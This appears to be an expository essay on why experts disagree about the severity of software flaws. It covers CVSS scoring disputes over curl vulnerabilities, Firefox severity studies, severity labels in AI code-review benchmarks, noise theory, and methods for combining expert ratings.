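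The researchers also proposed a way to score an automatic severity classifier when the human labels are unreliable. They divided the classifier's alpha with the human labels by the humans' alpha with one another, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the classifier agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. The ratio was 0.86 for Eclipse (0.510 / 0.595), and 0.77 and 0.82 for the other two projects. The abstract reports this as "77-86 % agreement", but the share of matching labels could be quite different from a ratio of two alphas.

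### Whose rating counts as correct

Croft, Babar and Li (2021), in *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources*, compared ratings from people with different jobs. They collected 2,455 bug reports about Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2021. Each report had a severity rating in Bugzilla, nearly always set by the person who filed it. Mozilla's security team later rated the vulnerability for a public advisory, and the NVD published a CVSS score.

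The Bugzilla severity was lower than the security team's rating in 74% of reports, which Croft and colleagues describe as underestimation. But most of the Bugzilla ratings were "normal", which Croft and colleagues counted as medium severity and Tian and colleagues excluded because it is the default. Many of the supposed underestimates may therefore come from reporters who never considered severity.

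The low ratings could still have done harm. Developers had given 94% of the reports a priority before the security team rated them, and reports whose severity rating didn't match the team's tended to get lower priority.

Croft and colleagues then looked for characteristics of a report that predicted whether its severity rating would match the team's. Reporters with older accounts, more submitted patches and more verified bugs matched the team less often. This is more surprising than the CVSS survey's finding that experience made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that experienced reporters may be busier or less cautious, or may lack security training.

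That explanation assumes, as the researchers acknowledge, that the security team is right, so every mismatch counts as the reporter's mistake. But the two scales measure different things. Bugzilla's is based on how badly a bug impairs the software and whether there is a workaround, while the security team considers how easily an attacker could exploit the bug and what that would do to users. If Firefox crashes on one oddly built web page, for example, a developer who follows Bugzilla's definitions could reasonably call the bug normal. The security team could just as reasonably call it critical if an attacker can use the crash to run code.

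The pattern of mismatches fits this explanation. Ratings in reports that mentioned a crash matched the team's less often than ratings in other reports. Only 15% of ratings matched in the largest category, flaws in how the program manages memory and other resources. For flaws that let hostile input through, whose danger is more obviously a matter of security, 48% matched. Experienced developers may also not bother with the Bugzilla field because they know the team will add its own rating to the report. If so, their ratings would match less often without their being any worse at judging severity.

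The measure of account age is also a problem, because Croft and colleagues count from the account's creation to the "current date", apparently the date they collected the data. Reports from 2011 can therefore only come from old accounts, while reports from 2021 can come from accounts of any age. If Firefox developers changed how they used the severity field over the decade, some of the apparent effect of experience could be due to the year of the report.

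If the NVD's ratings were treated as correct, Mozilla's own security team would appear to exaggerate often, because it rated 44% of the reports higher than the NVD did. In one Firefox release with ten vulnerabilities, two were in the team's top group and the NVD's bottom group. Croft and colleagues say it is unclear whether the team or the NVD is closer to the truth.

### A predictor's score depends on the labels

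Croft and colleagues also trained models to predict severity from a written description. They trained and tested a separate model for each combination of text and labels. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Text the model read | Reporters' labels | Security team's labels | NVD labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugzilla report | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.124 |
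| Mozilla advisory | 0.051 | 0.160 | 0.231 |
| NVD entry | 0.062 | 0.086 | 0.217 |

According to the abstract, inconsistent labels can degrade performance by up to 77%. That is the drop from 0.184 to 0.042 in the first row, from a poor model to one that barely beats guessing. The models were tested on only a tenth of the data, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. But someone who saw only the advisory row could call the same method nearly useless or modestly informative, depending on which labels they treated as correct.

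The researchers take the 0.231 in that row as a sign that the NVD's labels are of high quality, but it may also reflect how NIST's analysts work. They rely largely on public descriptions, so a model reading similar descriptions should find their labels easier to predict, whether or not they are right. The security team can draw on details that Mozilla leaves out of its brief advisories, which might make the team's ratings both better and harder to predict. A developer who chose reference labels because a model could learn them easily would risk favouring those that contain the least expert knowledge.

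### Severity labels in benchmarks for AI reviewers

Several recent benchmarks for AI code review also label defects by severity, in different ways. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-V4 Flash examines the eventual fix and judges the defect's impact, its reach and how easy it is to detect. A fixed rule then turns these judgments into a severity level. A defect is critical, for instance, if it causes lasting data corruption, data loss or a security bypass in a default or mainstream setup. As with the CVSS formula, the same judgments always give the same level, but people can still disagree about whether a setup is mainstream.

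*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) presents MCR-Bench, a benchmark whose six severity levels have the same names as Bugzilla's. Purely cosmetic defects are trivial, and those with an easy workaround are minor. The top two levels cover defects that can hold up integration or threaten the system's stability. These labels therefore depend partly on what a project chooses to block, so a change in its release policy could alter a defect's severity even if the defect's effects stayed the same.

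The benchmarks contain very different mixes of severity. In MCR-Bench, about 47% of defects are trivial or minor. In *CR-Bench* (2026), 90.2% of the 584 defects are medium or above. *CR-Bench* may contain worse bugs, or its threshold for "medium" may be lower. To find out, both sets of labellers would have to rate some of the same defects. Until then, a tool's success rates on severe defects in the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

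Agreement figures need the same care, because they may measure agreement on something other than severity. *CR-Bench-v2* labels defects by severity and also tests whether a language model could replace a human reviewer. But the comparison with three experts described earlier concerned the type of comment, and even perfect agreement on type would not show that the experts would give the bugs the same severity levels. For severity labels to serve as a reference, their creators would need to measure agreement on severity itself.

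*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses executable tests to measure how often AI reviewers catch the problems that human reviewers raised. This avoids arguments about whether a tool found a problem, but it doesn't measure how serious the problem was.

### Accepting a comment is a separate decision

Learning severity from what developers do might seem easier. Presumably a flaw mattered if they acted on the comment about it, and didn't if they rejected the comment. Projects already record many of these decisions, so collecting the labels would take almost no work.

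Rejection rates don't measure disagreement over severity well, because developers reject review comments for many reasons. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined developers' feedback on CodeRabbit, an AI review tool, and found that developers rejected 56.3% of its reviews, mainly because the suggestions were invalid or didn't fit the project's coding practices. Developers also rejected comments that repeated an earlier point, fell outside the scope of the change or objected to a deliberate trade-off. The 56.3% includes all of these reasons, so it can't be used to work out the share of valid comments that developers rejected as unimportant.

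Invalid suggestions have fallen by 7.5% since the release of the code review tool CodeRabbit, while suggestions that don't fit a project's practices have become more common. Developers are apparently spending less time on false alarms and more on comments that are technically sound but unwelcome. Some of these comments may describe real flaws that the developers consider minor, while others may only reflect a different taste in code.

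Even a reply that calls a suggestion unnecessary can be ambiguous. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) has a category for suggestions that developers thought they didn't need to implement. The example is a warning about timing, where the developer disputed that the flaw existed, answering, "I don't think there's a bug here". In another case, the developer accepted that there was a display problem but left it alone because the team hadn't settled the page's design. His reply doesn't show how serious he would have thought the problem was on a finished page.

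Developers in the same study also postponed suggestions they considered valid, either to a later change or indefinitely, and passed some to other people. A developer may only refer a serious flaw in another team's code to that team, so labels based on acceptance could rank the flaw below a spelling mistake. Comments can also have effects that acceptance doesn't capture. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) analysed developer replies to comments without a confirmed fix, and 14% of those replies showed that the comment had prompted a technical debate.

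Acceptance is hard to measure too. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing the discussion and actually repairing the problem. At the company Beko, for example, 73.8% of automated comments were marked as resolved, but this doesn't show how many problems were repaired. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* describes developers making the suggested change but leaving the comment open.

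A project could separate severity from acceptance by asking the developer to rate how much harm each confirmed flaw would do if nobody fixed it, and then to choose whether to fix it now, later or never, and give a reason. Ratings from a second developer with no deadline to meet would help show whether the first had underrated a flaw because fixing it was inconvenient. This would take longer than counting closed comments, but a project could do it for a random sample.

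## Why experts who accept the same flaw weigh it differently

A developer who rates how much harm a flaw would do if nobody fixed it has to consider what could happen, how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Written as a sum, this defines severity as expected loss:

severity = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome, given the flaw and the context) × (cost of the outcome to a particular party)

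The context is how people use the work and what protects them. The party is whoever the flaw harms, such as a company, its customers or the patients of a doctor who relied on a flawed paper. The probabilities should include only the risk that the flaw adds, because a server, for example, can also crash for other reasons.

When the context is one particular hospital, the formula gives what security specialists call risk. If the context is instead that someone has already typed a patient's weight with a comma, the formula gives the dosing bug's severity in the narrower sense, because it no longer includes the chance of the typing mistake.

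### Same probabilities, opposite order

Suppose an online pharmacy has two confirmed flaws and time to fix only one this month. Marta, who runs the service, and Jonas, who handles privacy complaints, agree on how likely each flaw is to cause a day-long outage or a leak of customer records. Marta puts the cost of an outage at €100,000 and a leak at €200,000, while Jonas puts them at €20,000 and €1,000,000. All the numbers are invented.

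| | Chance of outage | Chance of leak | Expected loss (Marta) | Expected loss (Jonas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | 20% | 1% | €22,000 | €14,000 |
| Flaw B | 2% | 5% | €12,000 | €50,400 |

Marta would fix Flaw A first, and Jonas would fix Flaw B first. The order depends only on how bad a leak is relative to an outage. Flaw A is 18 percentage points more likely than Flaw B to cause an outage, and Flaw B is 4 points more likely than Flaw A to cause a leak, so Flaw A is worse if a leak is less than 4.5 times as bad as an outage. For Marta, a leak is twice as bad as an outage, and for Jonas, it is 50 times as bad.

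Further testing of the software can't settle this. If Jonas and Marta are both estimating what the company would pay in refunds and fines, one of them may be wrong, and an accountant could help. But Jonas may be counting the harm to customers whose prescriptions become public, while Marta counts only the company's money. If they each wrote down which losses they were counting and who would suffer them, they would see that difference and could agree on whose losses to count. They might still disagree about how much a customer's privacy is worth.

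The CVSS formula gives a total loss of secrecy the same weight as a total loss of service, so anyone who values them differently has to adjust the score afterwards.

### The curl bug that scored 9.8

Stenberg, the curl maintainer, and the NVD disagreed about whether CVE-2020-19909 was a vulnerability at all, not just about how severe it was.

They did agree that there was a bug. A curl option called --retry-delay sets how many seconds the program waits before repeating a failed transfer. The program multiplied this number by 1,000 to get milliseconds, and a very large number could overflow, meaning that the result was too big for the computer to store and came out much smaller. Someone who asked for an enormous delay might therefore get a retry almost immediately. In *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023), Stenberg explains that this could happen on Windows with delays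 of more than about 25 days. (He also gives an example in which the wait shrinks to 384 seconds. A reader corrected this to 384 milliseconds, and the multiplication bears the reader out, but the slip makes no difference to his argument.)

The curl team received a report of the overflow in July 2019, classed it as a "plain bug" and fixed it two days later, according to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023). In August 2023 the bug appeared as a CVE requested by an unknown person, and NVD scored it 9.8. Stenberg asked MITRE, the organisation that manages the CVE list, to withdraw the entry. MITRE refused because it saw a "valid weakness" that could cause a denial of service, but it marked the entry as disputed. MITRE's *CVE-2020-19909* still has that tag.

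Stenberg argues that the bug gives an attacker nothing. It affects only someone who wants curl to wait for weeks, and one of his readers added that an attacker has no apparent way to set the delay. MITRE argues that curl might retry far more often than the user intended and overload another system. The description in NVD's *CVE-2020-19909* partly supports each side. It reports "no direct security impact on the curl user" but a theoretical impact on connected systems, which it calls "not especially plausible".

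The dispute is partly about whose losses count and partly about whether a very small expected loss is enough to make a bug a vulnerability. In this case, deciding whether a vulnerability existed already required judging how severe the bug was.

The 9.8 is harder to defend. It meant that a remote attacker without an account could do the maximum damage to secrecy, integrity and service. Twelve days after its first analysis, NVD changed five of its eight answers, and the score fell to 3.3. Ubuntu's *CVE-2020-19909* (2023) also rates the bug low. NVD had started from a one-sentence description that mentioned a "crafted value", which sounds like the work of an attacker. Miranda, Coutinho and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual CVSS Scoring Accounting for Vulnerability Batches*, explain that NVD assumes the worst case when it lacks context. But NVD's entry also linked to curl's fix, so more information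 was available. Better information removed most of the gap, but the two sides still disagreed about whether the bug deserved 3.3 or no score at all.

### Missing facts

A later dispute is a better test because curl's maintainers accepted that the vulnerability was real. The program can read passwords from a file called .netrc. If one website redirected curl to another, curl could send the first site's password to the second. According to curl's *netrc and redirect credential leak* (2024), this happened only if the file had an entry for the second site that lacked a password.

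The curl team rated the flaw, CVE-2024-11053, low. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave it 9.1, which is critical. According to heise online's *Vulnerability assessment*, CISA may add scores to entries it considers incomplete without consulting the organisation that issued them. In *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans*, Stenberg (2024) says he asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3 after security websites picked up the critical rating, and CISA lowered it to 3.4 the same day.

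CISA gave no reason for the change. But an organisation that had considered the flaw carefully would probably not cut its score by 5.7 points after one request, to below what the maintainer had asked for. More likely, whoever chose the first score had misunderstood the flaw. In *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), Stenberg argues that CISA's scorers have too little time and can't know all the products they deal with.

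Fuller descriptions would prevent some of these mistakes, as would asking the maintainer before publishing a score. Both would also help with project-specific rules, which Claude can't see when it rates a finding. But some relevant facts can't be found out. Stenberg says that curl runs in more than twenty billion installations, and nobody knows how many of them have a .netrc file with the gap the flaw requires. Two experts who had studied the code for a week could still estimate that number very differently.

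### Different assumed deployments

CISA also initially rated the attack as low complexity. Stenberg, who posts on Mastodon as bagder, asked how anyone would carry out such an attack. One person replied that if a user's setup exposes the password to another site, that site can get it trivially. The attack is easy if you assume the user's file has the gap, but difficult if you consider a typical curl user.

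But this can't fully explain the 9.1. OSV's *CVE-2024-11053* (2024) lists the answers used to calculate the final score, and changing just the attack complexity from high to low raises the score from 3.4 to only 4.7.

Miranda and colleagues give clearer examples of how deployment affects severity. Log4Shell is a flaw in a software component that many products include. The company Wibu scored it 8.6 in one of its products, where an attacker needs a valid certificate, and 9.5 in another, where the attacker needs no credentials. NVD gave it 10, which is right for the worst case, so the three scores don't contradict one another.

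The researchers collected 34,557 vulnerabilities that had scores from both NVD and a CNA, and found that the two gave different answers to at least one CVSS question for 22,646 of them (66%). They interpret the differences as a sign that CNAs take context into account. But this is an assumption of the study, and its own counts suggest that some of the differences have other causes. The percentages here come from those counts:

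| Who gave the other score | Vulnerabilities | Same as NVD | Higher than NVD | Lower than NVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDB | 2,659 | 3% | 2% | 95% |
| Red Hat | 735 | 39% | 15% | 46% |
| IBM | 1,002 | 44% | 16% | 40% |
| Cisco | 1,488 | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Wordfence | 1,056 | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| Patchstack | 2,135 | 11% | 52% | 38% |

VulDB is a vulnerability database that covers many companies' products, and context is unlikely to make nearly all of them safer than NVD rated them. NVD's habit of assuming the worst would produce some lower scores, but it should affect the other scorers in much the same way. VulDB probably has a milder scoring style. Miranda and colleagues mention that CNA teams can have inside information and that some are more conservative than others.

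The paper's best evidence that context affects scores comes from vulnerabilities that Siemens also scored. If Siemens and another CNA are responding to the same circumstances, their scores should differ from NVD's in the same direction. The variances and covariances in the paper imply that they tend to, with a correlation of about 0.58 between the two differences. But mistakes by NVD would also produce a correlation, because an error in NVD's score affects both differences. The correlation could also arise because Siemens sometimes copied the other CNA's score.

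Stating the assumed deployment next to each rating would show which disagreements arise only because experts assumed different deployments. Stenberg wants to go further and have every user or distributor score a flaw for their own purposes. That wouldn't help someone who has to give a single rating to a component used in thousands of products. To reach that rating, experts would have to decide how much weight each product deserves, and they could disagree about that too.

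### Vague criteria and different cut-offs

One reader of *CVSS is dead to us* suggests picking a vulnerability in software you don't use and trying to score it. Answering each question with "probably not" gives a low score, while "well, possibly" gives the highest. Two raters who choose different answers may agree that the chance is 5% but disagree about how likely something has to be before it counts.

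Definitions and worked examples help reduce this disagreement. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), three experts and an automated judge graded parts of financial models against written criteria. The judge agreed with the experts' consensus on 91.2% of the nearly mechanical items, 85.0% of those about assumptions and 82.9% of those about valuation. Agreement seems higher where the criteria leave less to interpretation, though the valuation questions may also have been harder. Written examples will never cover every new case, and raters may not follow them. For example, FIRST has published an answer to whether opening a web page counts as user interaction, but security experts still argue about it.

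Precise criteria can also be too coarse. According to *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels* (2023), the curl team rated CVE-2022-42915 medium, partly because an attacker would have very little time to exploit it. NVD gave it 9.8. A CVSS user can record a difficult attack by changing attack complexity from low to high, but here that change alone lowers the score only to 8.1, which is still above the medium range.

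Experts may also agree on the expected loss and still put it in different bands. If Marta calls any loss above €20,000 high and a colleague starts at €25,000, they will label Flaw A differently even though both expect it to cost €22,000. Publishing the cut-offs or recording the estimates would fix this. Small differences in the estimates would still move some flaws across a cut-off, and someone has to decide where to put it. That decision reasonably depends on what happens to flaws above the cut-off. Stenberg mentions companies whose contracts require them to deal with scanner alerts within a set number of days. A company with two engineers may want a higher cut-off than one with fifty.

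### Incentives

People who find flaws often gain from high ratings. When Stenberg wrote about CVSS in January 2025, curl paid people who reported vulnerabilities according to severity. Software makers and maintainers have the opposite incentive. Organisations that score other people's software may fear missing a dangerous flaw more than exaggerating a trivial one, especially if, as Stenberg complains, worried users contact the project rather than the scorer.

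Incentives and knowledge are hard to tell apart in the data. When Red Hat, IBM and Cisco scored a vulnerability differently from NVD, they more often scored it lower, which could mean that they were protecting their products or that they knew more about them. Wordfence and Patchstack, which sell protection for WordPress websites, more often scored higher. Higher scores might help their business, but they also know WordPress well. Finders don't always exaggerate the flaws they report. Harry Sintonen, who reported the curl password leak, alerted the project to the articles calling it critical.

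Paying raters the same amount whatever they conclude would remove the most direct incentive. So would using raters with no connection to the finder or the vendor. But outsiders usually know less about the software, so independent raters may make more mistakes because they lack facts.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation between judgements of the same case and divides it into three types. Level noise comes from some people being stricter than others on average. Pattern noise comes from people reacting differently to particular cases. Occasion noise comes from one person judging the same case differently on different occasions. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

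Here are two reviewers' invented severity scores for three flaws:

| | Flaw causing outages | Flaw causing leaks | Flaw causing wrong results | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewer 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Reviewer 2 is two points stricter on average, which is level noise. She also worries more about leaks than outages, while Reviewer 1 does the opposite, so there is pattern noise too. On the outage flaw these differences cancel out and both reviewers give a 6, so anyone who looked only at that flaw would think they had the same standards.

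*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book's ideas to cancer treatment, gives the relationship as

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise² is the variance between reviewers' scores for the same flaw, averaged over the flaws. In the table this is (0 + 4 + 1) / 3, or 1.67. Each reviewer's average is one point from the overall average of 6, so level noise² is 1, and the remaining 0.67 is pattern noise². Subtracting each reviewer's average would remove the level noise but leave the pattern noise. Pattern noise in this equation includes occasion noise, which can be measured only with repeat ratings.

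Different cut-offs mostly produce level noise, and different values mostly produce pattern noise. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that differences between judges explained more of the variation in ratings than differences between papers did. Much of this came from judges weighting the same characteristics of a paper differently. That part fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the data, so it doesn't seem to be an artefact of their statistical model. The ratings covered whole papers rather than single flaws, but reviewers who weigh a paper's strengths differently may well weigh its flaws differently too.

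Kahneman and his co-authors tentatively expect occasion noise to be a small share of the total in most settings. It may be larger for software vulnerabilities, since raters in the CVSS follow-up survey changed the severity band in 43% of their repeat ratings.

Averaging several independent ratings reduces occasion noise. If the same person rates a flaw four times without remembering her earlier ratings, the average has a quarter of the occasion variance of a single rating. Averaging doesn't remove stable differences between experts. Marta's and Jonas's estimates average €18,000 for Flaw A and €31,200 for Flaw B, which puts Flaw B first because Jonas's estimate for it is so large. Marta would have no reason to accept that ranking as a correction of her own view.

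Marta's disagreement with Jonas may not be noise. In the book, noise means unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be identical. Whether their ratings ought to be identical depends on whether there is a correct severity for both of them to find.

### Does disagreement show that there is no correct severity?

One could argue that there isn't, as follows:

1. Experts who accept that a flaw is real often disagree about how severe it is.
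2. Some of these disagreements would persist even if the experts knew all the relevant facts, used the same definitions and thought carefully.
3. If a flaw had a correct severity, experts in that position would agree on it.
4. Therefore some flaws have no correct severity.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3, and premise 1 is mainly evidence for premise 2. The argument leaves open whether other flaws have a correct severity, since experts might agree about many of them.

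Evidence from security, peer review and bug reports supports premise 1 well. Premise 2 is harder to establish, because none of those studies gave experts all the facts and unlimited time. Much of the disagreement they measured would probably disappear under those conditions. For example, NVD and CISA each lowered a curl score by more than five points within days, and raters who contradict their own earlier answers haven't reached a settled view. But the pharmacy example is a plausible case in which disagreement could persist even then, and the dispute over the black plastic study may be a real one.

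Premise 3 is doubtful for questions of fact. Suppose experts disagree about whether an attacker used a flaw before it was fixed, and nobody kept the records that would show it. They may never agree, but either an attacker used it or nobody did. Persistent disagreement about a probability may likewise mean only that no more evidence is available. The premise is more plausible for judgments about how bad an outcome is. If two people know everything a leak would do to the customers and still disagree about how bad that is, it is unclear what fact one of them could be missing.

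#### Some experts are mistaken

Someone who thinks each flaw has a correct severity can reply that persistent disagreement only shows that some experts are persistently wrong. Experts do make mistakes about severity. For example, the first score for the retry bug was wrong because it described an attack that nobody could carry out, and we can explain that mistake without appealing to anyone's values.

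This reply works less well for Marta and Jonas, since neither has a false belief about either flaw. Some philosophers would say that how much privacy matters has a correct answer, so at least one of the two is wrong. These philosophers may be right, and the argument from disagreement doesn't refute them without more support for premise 3. But a correct answer is of little use to a developer who needs a severity label if nobody can say how to find it.

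#### Severity is correct only relative to a context

On this view, asking how severe a flaw is without giving a context is like asking how far away Paris is without saying from where. Log4Shell can have a correct severity in each of Wibu's products without having one overall. Stenberg similarly says that a single score will never work for every environment. If he is right, experts who assume different deployments are answering different questions, and their disagreement is not evidence against each question having a correct answer.

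The expected-loss definition also makes severity relative to a party, which is sensible unless the party is always the expert who gives the rating. If she can assign whatever losses she prefers, she can hardly ever be wrong about them. Marta and Jonas could then each be right by their own standard, which would neither resolve their disagreement nor help the pharmacy decide what to repair first.

It is better to choose the party according to the decision. If the question is which flaw would do more harm to the pharmacy's customers, both experts can be wrong, and a survey of customers might change their minds. Some uncertainty will remain, because customers differ and many have never thought about how much a leak would matter to them. If any ratio between 3 and 6 is a reasonable reading of what customers want, Flaws A and B may have no correct order, because they swap places at a ratio of 4.5.

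Even when experts disagree about how bad each kind of harm is, some comparisons have a correct answer. For example, a Flaw C with a 25% chance of an outage and a 6% chance of a leak would be more likely than either of the other two flaws to cause each kind of harm. Anyone who wants to avoid outages and leaks should therefore consider it the worst of the three, however they weigh the two harms. An expert who accepted these probabilities but ranked Flaw C as less serious than Flaw A would be making a mistake.

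#### A shared convention can create a correct answer

Offside exists only because the rules of football define it, but a referee can still get an offside decision wrong. A scoring standard can create correct answers in the same way. Under FIRST's rules, the right answer to the Scope question for cross-site scripting is "changed", even though most raters in the CVSS survey answered "unchanged". Premise 3 fails here, because experts can disagree about what a rule requires even when the rule gives a definite answer.

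People also treat these answers as claims that can be true or false. The curl team considered publishing made-up CVSS scores so that CISA wouldn't add its own. They decided against it because answering the CVSS questions with things they didn't believe was too close to lying.

A convention is most useful when people need to coordinate. One defender of CVSS, replying to *CVSS is dead to us*, describes the base score as a standard starting point for each organisation's own assessment. Companies can compare two vendors' scores or write a repair deadline into a contract without first agreeing on how much a leak matters.

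But a score can follow the rules and still mislead someone about how much a flaw matters to them. If a convention requires raters to assume the worst when a description lacks detail, they may be correct to give a harmless bug a high score. A pharmacy that repaired its software in order of such scores could spend a week on a flaw that would never do it any harm. To be useful to the pharmacy, the convention would have to assume a deployment like its own and specify whose losses count and how an outage compares with a leak. Experts' estimates of expected loss could then be wrong, and further evidence could correct them. Somebody would still have to make those choices, and Marta and Jonas would probably make them differently.

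## Reference labels built from expert opinion

After the pharmacy has decided which deployment to assume and whose losses count, it still needs a severity label for each flaw. The obvious way is to ask several experts and combine their ratings, but the label can depend on how the pharmacy combines them.

In the CVSS survey by Wunder and colleagues, 97 people scored the stored cross-site scripting flaw. One person rated it none, three low, 44 medium, 37 high and 12 critical. The most common rating was medium, but the median was high, because only 48 people rated the flaw medium or lower. With the bands numbered from 0 (none) to 4 (critical), the mean was 2.58, which also rounds to high.

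### One expert or a majority

The easiest reference label to collect is one senior expert's rating. This is reasonable when that person knows something the others don't, which is one reason to defer to a maintainer. Otherwise, using it means assuming that the expert is both right and consistent, and raters in the CVSS follow-up often contradicted themselves. Jakob Nielsen, a software usability specialist, advised against trusting a single person's severity ratings for similar reasons.

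Picking the best expert is hard. *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation*, a copy of Nielsen's guide to inspecting software for usability problems, says that the best evaluator on one project may not be the best on the next, and that people who find few problems sometimes find the hardest ones. Nielsen was writing about finding problems. Picking the best judge of severity is harder still, because you would need some correct severities to compare the experts' judgments with.

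A majority vote can correct individual raters' mistakes. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time, and with five raters it is right 84% of the time. But this works only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. About 60% of the survey's participants got the Scope question wrong, by FIRST's answer key. If each rater has a 40% chance of being right, adding raters makes the majority less accurate while making the wrong answer look better supported. The majority is right 35% of the time with three raters, about 25% with 11, and only about 2% with 101.

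Voting also ignores how far apart the ratings are. Three votes for medium and two for low give the same label as three for medium and two for critical.

### What averaging can fix

An average uses all the ratings, and there is a standard formula for how much it helps. If a single rater's ratings have reliability r, meaning the intraclass correlation described earlier, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k independent raters:

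reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula holds because averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k but does not change the real differences between flaws. In the earlier example, those differences contributed a variance of 3, and strictness and noise together contributed an error variance of 2, so one rater's reliability was 3 / 5, or 0.6. With four raters, the error variance falls from 2 to 0.5, and the reliability of their mean is 3 / 3.5, or 0.86.

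| Reliability of one rater | Mean of 3 | Mean of 5 | Mean of 10 | Raters needed to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 3 |

The middle row uses the average reliability that Bornmann and colleagues found for reviewers of journal manuscripts. The first few raters improve the combined label the most, but when individual raters are unreliable, it takes many of them to produce a reliable one.

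The r in the formula has to suit how the ratings will be used. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, argues that treating agreement between raters as a single concept is imprecise and can mislead. An r that leaves out differences in how strict the raters are is fine for ranking repairs, but not for deciding whether an average crosses a threshold.

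Nielsen recommended averaging the severity ratings of usability problems and considered three evaluators enough for many practical purposes. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three ratings reaches a reliability of 0.8 only if a single rater's reliability is at least 0.57. In *Revisiting Heuristic Evaluation Methods*, Georgsson and colleagues followed much the same procedure. Evaluators independently rated a shared list of problems, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They point out that Nielsen doesn't discuss whether the raters need to agree. Without a measure of agreement, we can't tell whether three raters were enough.

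In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. The evaluators found 93 problems between them. Each then picked the ten most severe, and no problem was on all four lists.

Averaging ratings on Nielsen's scale can also hide what the raters meant. Princeton's *Heuristic Evaluation Handout* lists five ratings, where 0 means the rater doesn't agree that there is a usability problem at all, 2 means a minor problem, and 4 means a catastrophe that the developers must fix before release. If two raters give a 0 and two give a 4, the mean is 2, even though none of them thinks the problem is minor and they disagree about whether it exists. Checking that everyone accepts the flaw, then asking only about its severity, would avoid this.

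### What averaging can't fix

Suppose that a leak deserves an 8 out of 10, but a panel of experts who all trained in the same department, where nobody handled privacy complaints, rates it 6 on average. Individual ratings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single rating will typically be off by 2.8 points, the mean of four by 2.2, and the mean of 100 by 2.0. Adding raters averages out their individual errors but not the two-point error they all share.

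Agreement statistics won't reveal this shared blind spot, because they count it as a real difference between leaks and other flaws. *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias* similarly notes that shared leniency can make raters look more reliable than they are. An outside check, such as a few ratings from people with different training, can help.

Differences in values cause another problem, because there may be no error to remove. Suppose people like Marta give the pharmacy's Flaw A a 7 and Flaw B a 4, while people like Jonas give Flaw A a 4 and Flaw B a 9. A panel of seven Martas and three Jonases gives Flaw A an average of 6.1 and Flaw B an average of 5.5. With three Martas and seven Jonases, the averages are 4.9 and 7.5, and the order reverses. A panel of 10,000 people in either proportion would give the same averages as the panel of ten, and the extra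 people would only make it seem certain which flaw is worse.

So the choice of panel largely determines how severe the flaws are judged to be. In *Usability of Electronic Health Record–Generated Discharge Summaries*, five experts in designing systems for people looked for problems in simulated hospital discharge summaries, and five clinicians with outpatient experience then independently rated the severity of each problem. Using clinicians for the ratings was sensible because they had a better idea of how a confusing summary could affect a patient. A panel of patients might have given different ratings.

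### How many hospital deaths were preventable?

Combining ratings differently can also change a total. In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study of whether better care would have prevented hospital deaths. This judgment resembles a severity rating because it depends on how much difference a lapse in care made.

*Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001) describes a study in which 14 internists reviewed 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals, producing 383 reviews, or about three and a half per death. California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* reports that the doctors judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were "probably or definitely preventable". But the doctors often disagreed about which deaths were preventable.

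Most deaths in hospital are not preventable, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce enough of them to outnumber the real cases. In an invented example, better care would have prevented two out of 100 deaths. Each reviewer recognises a preventable death 80% of the time and wrongly calls an unpreventable one preventable 5% of the time, independently of the other reviewers.

| Rule for counting a death as preventable | Deaths counted, on average |
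|---|---|
| One reviewer says so | 6.5 |
| At least one of three says so | 16.0 |
| At least two of three say so | 2.5 |

Preventable deaths can look six times as common under one counting rule as under another, even when the reviewers and their habits are the same. With a single reviewer, about three-quarters of the deaths counted as preventable are not.

Hayward and Hofer adjusted for the variability and skew of the ratings and also asked how long the patients would otherwise have lived. They estimated that with optimal care only 0.5% of the patients who died would have lived three months or more in good cognitive health. The fall from 6% to 0.5% isn't all due to the statistics, because surviving three months in good cognitive health is a much stricter test than leaving hospital alive. California Healthline gives the study's national estimate as 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year. An earlier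 US Institute of Medicine report gave an upper estimate of 98,000, and *How many deaths are due to medical error?* found that the studies behind that report had never formally assessed how reliably reviewers judged whether a death was preventable.

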